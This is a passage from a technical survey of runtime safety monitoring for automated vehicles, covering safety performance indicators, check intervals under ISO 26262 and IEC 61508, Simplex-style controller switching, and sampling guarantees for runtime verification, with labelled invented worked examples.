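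A trigger for G2 could fail in the same way. Suppose the invented vehicle counts a miss whenever its lidar detects a pedestrian that the camera-based detector does not. If the detector misses 7 pedestrians in 1,000 miles but a deteriorating lidar finds only 3 of them, the recorded rate is 3 per 1,000 miles and the trigger does not fire. In thick fog, both sensors could miss the same people, so the recorded rate would fall as the vehicle became more dangerous.

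A vehicle cannot measure its own miss rate directly, so *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) suggests substitutes, such as uncertainty estimates from the detector's neural networks or conditions that affect perception, including weather, time of day and speed. The uncertainty estimates depend on the same camera images as the detector, so both may be wrong at the same time. The time of day can be read from a clock, independently of the camera, but it gives only a general indication of how well the detector is likely to perform.

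Monitoring software stops if the processor running it fails, so Schubert and colleagues suggest that the processor send a heartbeat, a message at regular intervals. Redundant hardware monitors these messages, and a missing heartbeat serves as the trigger.

Using different kinds of sensor helps to the extent that they fail under different conditions. Placing monitors at several points in the system also helps. When Gautham and colleagues delayed messages by flooding the simulated car's network, the network monitor detected the attack first, and a monitor on the braking controller detected its effects later. The braking monitor would have provided some protection if the network monitor had missed the attack.

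### Leading indicators, lagging indicators and meta-SPIs

Triggers are harder to derive for unforeseen events. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy look only for foreseeable challenges, and Ratiu and colleagues raise the objection that there may be no sufficient set of SPIs for a complex system in an open environment.

Lagging SPIs partly answer this objection. They count outcomes such as collisions, so they can reveal a problem whatever its cause, but only after harm has occurred. Leading SPIs count warning signs, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, and leave time to act only if engineers have chosen signs that precede the accident. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, and it highly recommends recalibrating leading indicators by comparing their predictions with later outcomes.

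Herd and Heinemann recommend giving leading and lagging indicators separate sub-claims under a shared parent claim. A leading indicator can then reduce confidence immediately, while a lagging one can do so only after enough outcomes have accumulated. This structure also avoids counting the same problem twice.

Ratiu and colleagues propose eight meta-SPIs, which monitor the SPI system to test whether its indicators work. One detects violations high in the argument that occur without any violation lower down. If the invented fleet recorded too many near misses with pedestrians while the indicators for G2, G3 and G4 stayed within their limits, the engineers would know that a low-level indicator was missing or ineffective.

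Other meta-SPIs monitor the people and procedures that respond to violations. If an SPI is violated again before engineers have finished analysing the previous violation, they are falling behind, and the operator needs to take immediate precautions. Repeated failures to find a cause indicate that the system needs better diagnostics. If violations continue after the operator has restricted the vehicles, the operator has to tighten the restrictions, up to grounding the fleet.

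Meta-SPIs can still be late. One of the eight detects accidents that had no low-level warning, so it can help prevent the next accident but not the first. Anomaly monitors can act earlier because they detect unfamiliar data even when the cause is unknown. However, they are limited by what they measure, as the example of the sunny pavement outside the school shows.

Periodic review covers some of the remaining gap. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect reviewers to check the existing criteria and also to look for missing monitors and changes in the surroundings. A reviewer who asked the town about planned building work could learn about the school before it opened.

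### Recalibrating a threshold or restructuring the argument

A fired trigger may also show that the trigger or the argument needs to change. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases using the example of automated trucks whose ODD excludes heavy snow. The trucks have to recognise heavy snow and manoeuvre to a safe state. An SPI tracks how often they fail to recognise the snow.

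If the SPI is violated, engineers look for the root cause. If they based the threshold on a poor assumption, they recalibrate it and leave the structure of the argument unchanged. Loba and colleagues expect many of these recalibrations early in commercial service. If the trucks really are driving through heavy snow without recognising it, the engineers may have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors. This requires a structural update, in which they add, remove or replace parts of the argument.

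Sometimes the fault is in the template the engineers used to build the argument. The template in the example covers recognising an exit from the ODD, but has no claim that the truck then starts its safety manoeuvre. Adding the claim to the template as well as to this truck's argument prevents the same omission in future arguments.

Recalibration is quicker than restructuring, so engineers may be tempted to raise a threshold until the alarms stop. For the invented vehicle, they could justify moving the trigger from 3.3 to 3.6 misses per 1,000 miles, because G2 allows 5. But raising the limit of 5 would weaken a claim that the assessors had approved, so the assessors would need to examine it again.

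### Judgement and evidence

The thresholds in all of these methods, such as the 10% margin and the single standard deviation, depend on judgement. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that theirs may need extensive tuning, and Schubert and colleagues leave thresholds out of their process.

Judgement can also determine which claims have an indicator. Laxman and colleagues ask experts to rate, from 0 to 1, how far they accept each lowest-level claim and how much information they have about it. A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus its information score. Claims above an uncertainty threshold are searched for defeaters, and those that engineers cannot settle without field data receive SPIs.

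In their example, a driving function for roadworks, the five lowest-level claims had uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.2 selected three claims, from which the process produced four SPIs. One measures how often the vehicle first detects an object too late. A threshold of 0.4 would have selected only one claim, and it was not the claim about early detection. Experts who are confident but wrong would also leave a claim without an indicator. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy avoid this by questioning every element, although that takes more work.

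There is little evidence yet that any of these methods produces triggers that fire in time on real roads. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy used a simplified example and left trials by independent engineers to future work. Ratiu and colleagues had not validated their meta-SPIs, Laxman and colleagues had not yet collected field data, and Denney and Pai used illustrative numbers with a preliminary tool. Gautham and colleagues went further by injecting faults, but only in simulation. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) find that dynamic safety cases in general are still rarely applied in practice, and they use robots that work alongside people as a test case.

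Schubert and colleagues ran the most realistic trial, using their process in a project with about 40 institutions and four prototype vehicles. Safety engineers worked down from requirements, while specialists in each function worked up from known faults, such as dirt on a lens or an overheating processor. The process clarified who was responsible for what and helped the teams specify the data connections that monitors need. The project did not fully trace each requirement to its connection, and the trial did not measure how many violations the resulting monitors would catch.

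## Checking at fixed intervals and how long the interval may be

A timer triggers fixed-interval checks, so engineers don't have to predict which event would reveal a problem, but they do have to choose the period, T. If a false claim can hurt someone within seconds, T depends on how fast the danger develops. If the harm builds up over days, T can depend on the resources the checks require.

### How long a violation waits for a check

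Suppose a claim becomes false at a random moment and stays false. The wait until the next check is equally likely to have any length from 0 to T, so it averages T/2 and never exceeds T. The check then needs an evaluation time E to reach its verdict. This gives:

- average detection delay = T/2 + E
- worst-case detection delay = T + E

*Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a textbook that covers machine inspection, also gives T/2 as the average time between a failure and the inspection that finds it.

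Both formulas apply to lasting violations, since a violation that ends before the next check may go undetected. They also assume that each check uses current readings. If a reading can be 0.05 seconds old, a check that starts just after a failure may still pass, and the worst-case delay grows by 0.05 seconds.

The average is also unreliable when failures do not occur at random moments. For example, the timer that starts the check might also start a logging program immediately afterwards, and that program might sometimes crash the lidar's software. Nearly every crash would then go undetected for about a full period.

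### The time-to-harm condition

A fixed interval is short enough if the vehicle can detect a failure and respond before harm becomes possible, even when the failure comes just after a check:

T + E + R ≤ H

Here R is the reaction time, from the verdict to a safe state, and H is the time from the fault to harm.

In an invented example, an automated vehicle is moving through a crowded street at 10 mph. Low sun is dazzling its cameras, so it depends on its lidar. If the lidar fails, the vehicle could hit someone 1.0 second later. A check takes 0.05 seconds, and hard braking stops the vehicle in 0.6 seconds. The interval between checks, T, must therefore satisfy T + 0.05 + 0.6 ≤ 1.0, so it can be at most 0.35 seconds.

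Setting the interval from the average delay would make it dangerously long. With T = 0.7 seconds, the average delay is 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.4 seconds, and the vehicle stops after 1.0 second on average. But in half of all lidar failures the delay would be longer than average, and the vehicle would still be moving at the one-second limit.

Filtering out false alarms also takes time. If the program reports a fault only after three failed checks in a row, the worst-case wait is 3T, and T must fall to about 0.117 seconds. A vehicle that checks each of its 20 scans a second easily meets this limit, because its T is 0.05 seconds and its worst-case wait is 0.15 seconds.

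On real hardware, a filter's deliberate wait can account for almost the whole delay in detecting a fault. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports detection times for four faults on a robot. The robot detected a stalled neural-network processor in about 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. Detecting a lost heartbeat took 52 milliseconds, including a deliberate wait of 50, and detecting a sensor fault took 2,010 milliseconds, including a deliberate wait of 2,000. Unlike the invented vehicle in the low sun, the robot can tolerate such waits, and even a 40-second restart, because a second computer keeps working in the meantime.

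The evaluation time must also be a worst case, which is difficult to establish for automated driving software. According to *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a fixed worst-case running time is too pessimistic, while an average is unsafe. The paper favours probabilistic limits, such as a running time that the software exceeds no more often than the safety goal tolerates. Industrial practice is stricter. Under IEC 61784-3, a standard for safety networks described in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, engineers add up the maximum guaranteed delays and use measurements only to check that the calculation is plausible.

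The stricter approach suits a simple rule, such as counting the points in a lidar scan, but may be impractical for software whose running time depends on how many people and cars are in view. If the longest evaluation in the example took 0.4 seconds, E and R would use up the entire second and no interval would be short enough. The engineers would have to simplify the check, speed up the reaction or lower the vehicle's speed.

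### Time limits in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, contains the same condition under other names. It covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, give its definition of the time available, and *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains the intervals that have to fit inside it:

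- The fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) is the minimum time from a fault in the system to a possible hazardous event. The blog post *FTTI* (2024) includes the rest of the definition, "if the safety mechanisms are not activated".
- The fault detection time interval runs from the fault to its detection.
- The fault reaction time interval runs from detection to a safe state.
- The fault handling time interval is the sum of detection and reaction. It must be less than the FTTI.

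A hazardous event is a dangerous situation that may not end in an accident. According to ISO's guidelines to the standard (2018), the outcome depends on whether anyone is exposed to the hazard and whether the people involved can control it. The FTTI can therefore end before harm occurs, which makes the standard's limit somewhat stricter than H.

Finding the FTTI is harder than using it. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) points out that the standard requires engineers to identify this interval and divide it up, but gives very little guidance on how. Jones and colleagues add that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. If a second engineer put the onset of danger in the lidar example at 0.8 seconds instead of 1.0, the longest permissible interval would drop from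 0.35 to 0.15 seconds.

To define the onset more objectively, Jones and colleagues calculate a hazard score from 0 to 100, using factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. They measure how long the score takes to pass a threshold after a fault, though people still have to choose that threshold. The shortest time for each hazard becomes its FTTI.

The reaction can also take longer when the system cannot just switch off. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a driving system with a fallback channel that takes over after a failure. The logic that selects the channel has to complete every step of the switch within the FTTI. If many computers share the work, their delays add up. A central computer shortens the total delay, but its failure could disable the whole system.

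These intervals suit G3, the claim that the lidar works, but not G2 if the pedestrian detector works as designed and still misses too many people, because the ISO standard does not cover a system's nominal performance.

### Diagnostic tests in IEC 61508

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems that industrial plants use directly. In IEC 61508, the equivalent of the FTTI is the process safety time. According to the definition Analog Devices quotes, it starts when the equipment or its control system fails in a way that could lead to a hazardous event, and ends when action "has to be completed" to prevent that event.

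*Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, instead ends the period at the hazardous event. The difference matters when an action takes effect slowly. Suppose a tank would burst 30 seconds after a failure, and its pressure continues to rise for 5 seconds after a relief valve opens (invented figures). The period by this definition is 30 seconds, but the valve has to open within 25.

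The diagnostic test interval is the time between automatic tests for faults inside the safety system. IEC 61508 requires this interval plus the time needed to reach or maintain a safe state to be less than the process safety time. The table compares the two standards, with T = 0.3 seconds for the invented lidar check.

| Period | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 | Lidar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault to detection, at worst | Fault detection time interval | Diagnostic test interval, plus any evaluation time | 0.35 s |
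| Detection to safe state | Fault reaction time interval | Time to perform the specified action | 0.60 s |
| Both together | Fault handling time interval | Sum of the two times above | 0.95 s |
| Time available | Fault tolerant time interval | Process safety time | 1.00 s |

IEC 61508 offers an alternative for safety functions that have to act more than once a year. The diagnostic test may instead run at least 100 times as often as the dangerous condition that triggers the function. In an example from exida's *the meaning of diagnostic test interval and its impact on the performance*, a dangerous condition occurs once a week (every 168 hours), so the test has to run at least every 1.68 hours.

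At this ratio, a fault goes undetected on average for half a test interval, or one two-hundredth of the average time between dangerous conditions. If those conditions arise at random, the chance that one occurs before a test finds the fault is about 0.5%.

This guarantee is weaker than the time-to-harm condition. If a pedestrian crosses in front of the invented vehicle once a minute, the ratio of 100 permits an interval of 0.6 seconds, but the vehicle in the low sun needs 0.35 seconds or less. exida also warns that the factor of 100 does not always apply, and that engineers can calculate more accurate factors even when the ratio is as low as 2.

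Redundancy makes the interval less critical. If a machine has two independent safety channels, the second can still stop it while a fault in the first remains undetected. Analog Devices cites European recommendations that such machinery be tested at least once a year at one level of required reliability and at least once a month at the next level up. These intervals are very long by automotive standards. A car can test itself whenever someone starts it, but an industrial safety system may run for 20 or 30 years without being switched off.

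Some faults escape the automatic tests, so engineers periodically take a safety system out of use for a more thorough proof test. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, also uses the half-interval average. It multiplies the dangerous failure rate of a rarely used protective device by half the proof test interval to get the average probability that the device fails when needed. For example, a device with 0.02 dangerous failures a year and an annual test (invented figures) would fail about 1 in 100 of the times it was needed. The formula assumes that repairs take little time compared with the interval.

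### Switching to a safe controller

Some systems use a fixed-interval check to act before a claim becomes false. In runtime assurance, software monitors a system in operation and switches it to a provably safe mode when necessary. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, combines an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe with a verified safe controller that is slower or less efficient. A decision module checks the system periodically and selects which controller to use.

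In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built a programming framework on this design and tested it on a surveillance drone. At each check, the decision module considers every state the drone could reach, whatever the advanced controller does. If any of those states lies outside a defined safe region, the safe controller takes over.

The safe region must exclude collisions and also states from which no controller could prevent one, as when a drone is flying at full speed towards a wall one centimetre away. Desai and colleagues therefore require that, from any state in the region, the safe controller can keep the drone inside it.

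They also require the decision module to look two periods ahead. In one of their examples, the module runs every 150 milliseconds and the safe controller every 60. Suppose the module looked only 150 milliseconds ahead:

1. At 0 milliseconds, it finds that the drone cannot leave the safe region before 150, so the advanced controller stays in control.
2. At 150 milliseconds, the drone may have reached the edge of the region. The module switches to the safe controller.
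3. The safe controller may not issue its first command for another 60 milliseconds, and by then the drone may be outside.

If the check at 0 milliseconds passes with a look-ahead of 300 milliseconds, the drone cannot leave before 300 milliseconds. If the next check fails, at least 150 milliseconds remain, and the safe controller runs at least twice in that time. This is the time-to-harm condition again, with one period to detect the danger and one to react to it.

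The proof that the drone stays safe uses the same reasoning for each interval between checks. If the advanced controller stays in control, the drone cannot leave the region before the next check. If the safe controller takes over, it does so in time and then keeps the drone inside.

A longer look-ahead makes the system more cautious. At 4 metres a second, a drone covers 1.2 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the module has to switch roughly that far before the safe controller would need to brake. Running the module every 50 milliseconds would shrink the margin to 0.4 metres, but the module would have to run three times as often.

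The advanced controller regains control only when the drone is in a smaller, safer region, from which no action could take it out of the larger region within two periods. This prevents an immediate switch back to the safe controller. Very short periods can still increase the number of switches, because they narrow the zone between the two boundaries. Desai and colleagues leave the choice of period to the programmer. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also prevents immediate switching back, using a timer that gives the safe controller time to stabilise the robot before it returns control.

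In the path-tracking design, the decision module predicts the result of the advanced controller's proposed command only one control period ahead, and switches to the safe controller if the robot is about to leave the safe region. One period can be enough if the safe controller's command replaces the rejected one in the same cycle, because then there is no reaction delay to allow for.

Looking further ahead can take a lot of computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that reduce this computation by calculating simple switching conditions in advance, and others that run a full analysis only when a one-step prediction leaves the recoverable region. Some designs verify sequences of commands during operation and fall back on a stored safe sequence if verification doesn't finish in time.

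SOTER's guarantee also depends on assumptions that the decision module does not check. The module trusts the software that estimates the drone's position. In the drone study, all obstacles were stationary and mapped, and there was no wind. An outdated map can therefore make the module's checks wrong, as it can with the invented vehicle's position check.

### The cheapest interval when harm builds slowly

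Many violations cause gradual losses instead of sudden danger. Suppose one of the example vehicle's cameras slips slightly out of alignment. The lidar still protects pedestrians, but the vehicle brakes needlessly and the operator refunds some of its passengers. Checking more than once a second would be pointless, and the operator can look for the interval with the lowest total cost.

Let c be the cost of one check, λ the rate at which violations begin, and L the loss per day while a violation is undetected. With one check every T days, checking costs c/T per day. Each violation goes undetected for T/2 days on average, which adds λLT/2 per day. The total is

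cost per day = c/T + λLT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The minimum is where the slope, −c/T² + λL/2, equals zero:

T* = √(2c/(λL))

If a check costs $4, violations begin at a rate of 0.01 per day, and each day a violation goes undetected costs $50 (invented figures), then T* is √(8/0.5) = √16 = 4 days.

| Interval | Checks, per day | Undetected violations, per day | Total, per day |
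|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $4.00 | $0.25 | $4.25 |
| 2 days | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| 4 days | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 8 days | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| 16 days | $0.25 | $4.00 | $4.25 |

The operator does not need precise figures, because halving or doubling the best interval raises the cost by only 25%. For example, if the true rate of violations is four times the estimate, the best interval is 2 days instead of 4, and checking every 4 days costs 25% more than checking every 2.

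The formula is accurate when λT is small, meaning that the claim is nearly always true at the start of an interval and rarely fails during it. In the example, λT is 0.04, and the exact cost of undetected violations is only about 1% lower than the formula gives. With an interval of 100 days, λT would be 1, and the formula would give a cost of $25 a day. The exact cost would be about $18 a day, because a camera that is already out of alignment cannot slip out of alignment again.

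The calculation comes from inspection theory, which Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan developed in the 1960s for equipment whose failures only an inspection can reveal. Kaio and Osaki (1988) call the Barlow, Hunter and Proschan policy the most famous of its kind. It allows unequal intervals, and the best intervals generally get shorter if a part becomes more likely to fail as it wears. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats frequent checks as a continuous rate that can vary over time, and gives a schedule for when the probability of failure is unknown. In the camera example, if wear gradually raised the rate of violations from 0.01 to 0.04 per day, the interval should shrink from 4 days to 2.

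Checks can also miss a violation, a case that *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* covers. If each check has an independent 80% chance of finding the misaligned camera, the average delay rises from T/2 to 0.75T and the best interval falls to about 3.3 days. The delay also no longer has an upper limit, since any number of checks in a row could miss the fault. An unlimited delay may be acceptable for refunds, but a lidar check that could miss faults in this way would not satisfy the time-to-harm condition at any interval.

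### Predictable load and wasted checks

Fixed intervals are popular in safety-critical systems because engineers can calculate in advance how much computing time the checks will need. The invented lidar check takes 0.05 seconds and runs every 0.3 seconds, so it uses one sixth of a processor's time. That share stays the same in an emergency, when many readings change at once and other software also needs computing time. If the engineers reserve it, they can prove that the worst-case detection delay is 0.35 seconds.

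A timer also works when data stop arriving. *Maxwait* (2026) gives the example of an emergency braking system that combines lidar and radar. If incoming data trigger the braking software, it may be left waiting when a sensor stops sending data. A timer lets the software detect within a limited time that one or both inputs are missing, even if the entire network has failed, as long as the local computer is still running.

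When checks run at fixed intervals, many of them find nothing. The hypothetical vehicle checks its lidar every 0.3 seconds, or 120,000 times in a ten-hour day. If the lidar fails once a year, the vehicle performs about 44 million checks to find one failure. Whether an event-triggered monitor would use less computation depends on how often its events occur.

Much of this waste comes from setting the interval for the worst situation. The limit of 0.35 seconds applies to a crowded street in low sun, but a fixed-interval check runs just as often on an empty road or in the depot. The operator could turn the check off while the vehicle is parked, but the vehicle would then have to run it before moving, which would make the start of each journey a trigger.

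## Violations that begin and end between checks

A system that makes 120,000 lidar checks a day, spaced 0.3 seconds apart, will usually miss a dropout of 0.1 seconds because it begins and ends between two checks. Engineers can prove for some claims that the interval between checks is short enough to catch every violation, but for others they can only estimate how likely a miss is.

### The chance of a miss

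Suppose checks are T apart and a violation lasts D, which is less than T. A check catches the violation only if the violation begins within the last D before that check. If it begins at a random moment, the probability of this is D/T, so

probability of a miss = 1 − D/T

A check that runs once a second misses 70% of violations that last 0.3 seconds. Running it twice a second lowers that to 40%, and running it at least every 0.3 seconds catches them all.

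Filtering out false alarms makes short violations harder to catch. If the program runs 20 checks a second and reports a violation only after three failed checks in a row, those three checks span 0.1 seconds. The program never reports a violation shorter than that, may miss one that lasts between 0.1 and 0.15 seconds, and always reports one that lasts at least 0.15 seconds.

Like the average detection delay, the formula assumes random timing. A check that runs once a second can miss every dropout caused by another program that also runs once a second. Randomly varying the checking interval by small amounts would let the check catch some of them.

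An interval that meets the time-to-harm condition is shorter than the time a fault needs to cause harm. A lidar dropout that ends between two such checks is therefore too short to cause a collision by itself, but it may be an early sign of a worse fault. Suppose a loose connector causes twelve dropouts a day, each lasting 0.1 seconds. A check every 0.3 seconds records four of them on average. If an inspection is triggered only when more than five are recorded in a day, these dropouts usually won't trigger one, although the true number is more than twice the limit. The operator could estimate the true number by multiplying the count by the ratio of the check interval to the dropout duration, but the checks don't measure the duration.

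Short violations also matter when a rule concerns order or timing. Suppose the vehicle's software must stop the vehicle before unlocking the doors. If it unlocks the doors first, the vehicle still ends up stationary with its doors unlocked, so a later check finds nothing wrong.

### Sampling a program without missing a change

Bonakdarpour and colleagues prove in *Time-triggered Runtime Verification* that a monitor can catch every such violation if engineers know the program's code and how fast it can run. The time between samples must be no longer than the shortest possible time between two changes in the monitored variables.

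To find the longest safe sampling period, they draw a control-flow graph of the program. Each point in the graph is a piece of the program, and each arrow leads to a piece that can run next. The number on an arrow is the shortest time that the piece before it can take. They then remove the pieces that change no monitored variable and add up the times along each route between the remaining pieces. If two routes connect the same changes, they keep the faster one. The longest safe period is the smallest number on any arrow that leaves a change.

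The following invented program takes the vehicle from one stop to the next. The monitor watches two variables, which record whether the doors are locked and whether the vehicle is moving. An asterisk marks each step that changes either variable.

1. Lock the doors* (1 ms).
2. Check that the route is loaded (1 ms). If it is not, load it (20 ms).
3. Start moving* (1 ms).
4. Drive to the next stop (at least 5,000 ms).
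5. Stop moving* (1 ms).
6. Unlock the doors* (1 ms).
7. Wait for passengers (at least 3,000 ms), then return to step 1.

| Change | Next change | Shortest time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | Start moving | 2 ms |
| Start moving | Stop moving | 5,001 ms |
| Stop moving | Unlock the doors | 1 ms |
| Unlock the doors | Lock the doors | 3,001 ms |

The 20 milliseconds for loading the route do not count, because the program sometimes skips that step. The longest safe sampling period is 1 millisecond. If a programmer swaps steps 5 and 6, the doors unlock 1 millisecond before the vehicle is recorded as stationary. A monitor that samples every 10 milliseconds misses the violation 90% of the time, while one that samples every millisecond always catches it.

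Bonakdarpour and colleagues prove that the samples lead to the same verdict as a complete record of the program's states, provided the rule is written in linear temporal logic without the operator "next". This logic expresses conditions such as "always", "eventually" and "until". At any moment the verdict on a rule is true, false, or not yet known if it depends on the rest of the run.

That operator requires something to be true in the program's next state. For example, a rule might require the program to switch on the brake lights in the next state whenever it commands braking. If a sample shows both the command and the lights on, it does not show whether the lights came on immediately or a few states later. Engineers can often replace such a rule with a time limit, such as 50 milliseconds, and the theorem can be extended to a version of the logic that includes time limits.

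The proof also assumes that the monitor can read the variables and evaluate the rule within one sampling period. In the example, the monitor has 1 millisecond, whereas the lidar check in the previous section took 50 milliseconds. Running the evaluation on a separate processor core can help the monitor meet this limit.

The monitor's checking period depends on best-case running times, which are easier to find than the worst-case times needed to limit detection delay. Chip makers publish the minimum number of clock cycles for each instruction. If the program runs more slowly than that, its changes happen further apart and the monitor still catches them all. New software needs a new calculation only if it brings two changes closer together.

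The theorem is harder to apply to a whole vehicle because it covers a single sequential program. A vehicle runs many programs on several computers, and two of them might change monitored variables at the same instant, in which case no sampling period would separate the changes.

A learned component does not necessarily make the timing harder. If the pedestrian detector writes one result for each camera frame, one sample per frame captures every result. But G2 is about the pedestrians the detector misses, and a miss changes no variable in the program. The theorem guarantees an accurate record of what the software did, which may differ from what happened in the street.

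### Saving changes between samples

Most samples are wasted at a sampling period of 1 millisecond because the example program spends nearly all its time driving or waiting. Bonakdarpour and colleagues lengthen the period by having the program save some of its changes in a history buffer, a small area of memory that the monitor reads at its next sample.

If the program saves both variables immediately after it unlocks the doors, the saved values show whether the vehicle was still moving. The 1-millisecond gap then no longer matters, and the longest safe sampling period becomes 2 milliseconds. If the program also saves both variables after the vehicle starts moving, the period rises to 3,002 milliseconds, which is the shortest time between the two changes that the program does not save. Together, the two extra instructions reduce the number of samples by a factor of about 3,000.

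The buffer prevents missed violations but does not make detection faster. If the doors unlock while the vehicle is moving, the monitor may not detect this for three seconds, which could be too late for a passenger leaning on a door. Engineers therefore still need the time-to-harm condition and can include a maximum delay for each variable when choosing the period.

A program also cannot save every change in a loop, because the loop might run any number of times between samples and fill the memory. It must leave at least one change in each loop for the monitor to sample. The example program is one large loop, so the monitor's sampling period cannot exceed 8,005 milliseconds, the shortest time that one pass through the loop can take.

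Each save takes memory and running time, so engineers want the fewest saves that allow a given period between checks. The number of possible combinations doubles with each change that could be saved, so 40 changes give more than a trillion. Bonakdarpour and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a proposed set of saves works, but no known algorithm always finds the smallest set in time polynomial in the size of the program.

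The proof uses vertex cover, an NP-complete problem. Suppose every arrow in a graph stands for 1 millisecond and the target period is 2 milliseconds. Every arrow is then too short, so the program must save the change at at least one end of each arrow. Finding the fewest saves means finding the fewest points that touch every arrow, which is the vertex cover problem.

Engineers can solve the problem with a general-purpose optimisation program or accept a solution slightly worse than the best. *Methods for Reducing Monitoring Overhead in Runtime Verification* (Wu, 2013) tests three fast approximate methods. The near-optimal solutions made little difference to the programs' memory use or running time, and Wu concludes that NP-completeness is probably not an obstacle.

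### Physical quantities with a limited rate of change

A vehicle's speed is limited, so if it is far enough inside its permitted area at each check, it cannot have left the area and returned between checks.

Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, turn this idea into a general guarantee. Let m be the safety margin at the samples, T the longest time between samples and L the fastest rate at which the quantity can change. The rule holds at every moment, including between samples, if

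m > L × T

For the invented vehicle at 30 mph, L is 13.4 metres a second. If its position is checked once a second and is always more than 13.4 metres inside the mapped area, the vehicle has never left. For a simple boundary like this one, a margin of 6.7 metres is enough to confirm afterwards that the vehicle stayed inside, because every moment between two checks is within half a second of one of them. The full 13.4 metres also guarantees that the vehicle will stay inside until the next check.

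Measurement errors increase the margin required. *Offline and online energy-efficient monitoring of scattered uncertain logs* (Ghosh and André, 2022) replaces each reading with a range of possible values and each time stamp with a range of possible times. If the vehicle's position could be wrong by 3 metres and its time stamp by 0.2 seconds, the margin must grow by 3 metres for the position error and 2.7 metres for the timing error, to a total of about 19 metres.

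More complicated rules also have a margin. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, describe it as how much a signal can be disturbed before the rule's verdict changes. Software calculates the margin from the distances at the samples, using the smallest distance where several conditions must all hold and the largest where any one is enough.

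In one of their 2007 examples, a signal follows the curve sin t + sin 2t. Whenever it reaches 1.5 or more, it must fall to −1 or less between π and 2π time units later. The signal can change by at most 3 per time unit, so it can move by at most 0.6 between samples taken 0.2 apart. The margin of 0.7428 is greater than this, so the rule also holds between samples. With samples 0.25 apart, the limit would be 0.75, and the same margin would be too small to guarantee this.

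Rules with time windows need a further condition, since a rule about what happens between one and two seconds from now is trivially satisfied if no sample falls in that window. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by keeping the sampling interval below a third of the shortest window. They also make the rule slightly stricter. For example, if something must always hold in a window, they require it to hold for one sampling interval on either side too.

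If the margin is too small, the samples do not show whether the rule held between them. It may still have held, because few signals change at their maximum rate for long. More detailed knowledge of the system can settle some of these cases. *Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems* (Waga, André and Hasuo, 2021) uses a "bounding model", which allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. In the paper's example, two vehicles driving close together report their positions every 10 seconds, and the monitor checks for collisions by computing everywhere each vehicle could have been between reports. In the first 10 seconds the two regions do not overlap, so the vehicles cannot have collided. In the next 10 seconds they do overlap, and the monitor raises an alert, which may be false.

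It would be simpler to draw a straight line between the reported positions, but Ghosh and André warn that such guesses can lead the monitor to report a system as safe when it was not. But without any limit on how the system can move, the monitor would always have to report a possible violation.

The guarantee holds only if the vehicle obeys the 30 mph limit used to calculate the 13.4 metres above, and that limit is itself part of the ODD claim being checked. If a software fault made the vehicle drive at 60 mph, it could leave the mapped area and return between two checks that both showed a margin of 14 metres. Engineers should instead base the calculation on the highest speed the vehicle can physically reach.

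It is harder to find a limit on how quickly the quantities a vehicle perceives can change. Pedestrians walk at a limited speed, but when a child steps out from behind a van, the distance to the nearest visible pedestrian can drop from 40 metres to 5 in a single frame. A neural network's output can also jump when its input changes only slightly. A detector might give a pedestrian a confidence of 0.9 in one frame and 0.2 in the next, so a comfortable margin in one frame does not guarantee one in the next. Even if the vehicle checks these quantities in every frame, it cannot rule out a violation between frames.

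### Estimating what happened in a gap

Sometimes a monitor cannot avoid gaps between checks. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) discusses systems that switch monitoring off whenever it is about to exceed its share of computing time. If there is no usable bound on what could have happened during a gap, the monitor can still estimate the probability of a violation.

In *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011) use a hidden Markov model to estimate how likely it is that a system broke a rule during a gap in monitoring. The model represents the system as a set of states that the monitor cannot observe directly, with probabilities for moving between states and for each observation in each state. The algorithm uses these probabilities to work out which states the system may have reached during the gap and whether it may have broken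 the rule on the way. The next observation makes some of these possibilities more likely and others less. If the number of missed events is unknown, the algorithm averages over the possible numbers.

A simplified version for the invented lidar has two states, working and dropped out, and moves in steps of 0.1 seconds. Once the lidar has dropped out, it has a one-in-three chance of recovering at each step, so a dropout lasts 0.3 seconds on average. The monitor checks once a second and finds the lidar working both times. The probability that it dropped out in between depends on the condition of its connector:

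| Connector | Chance of dropping out, per step | Chance of a dropout between two passed checks | Chance of at least one in a minute of passed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.01% | 0.07% | 4% |
| Loose | 1% | 6.9% | 98.6% |

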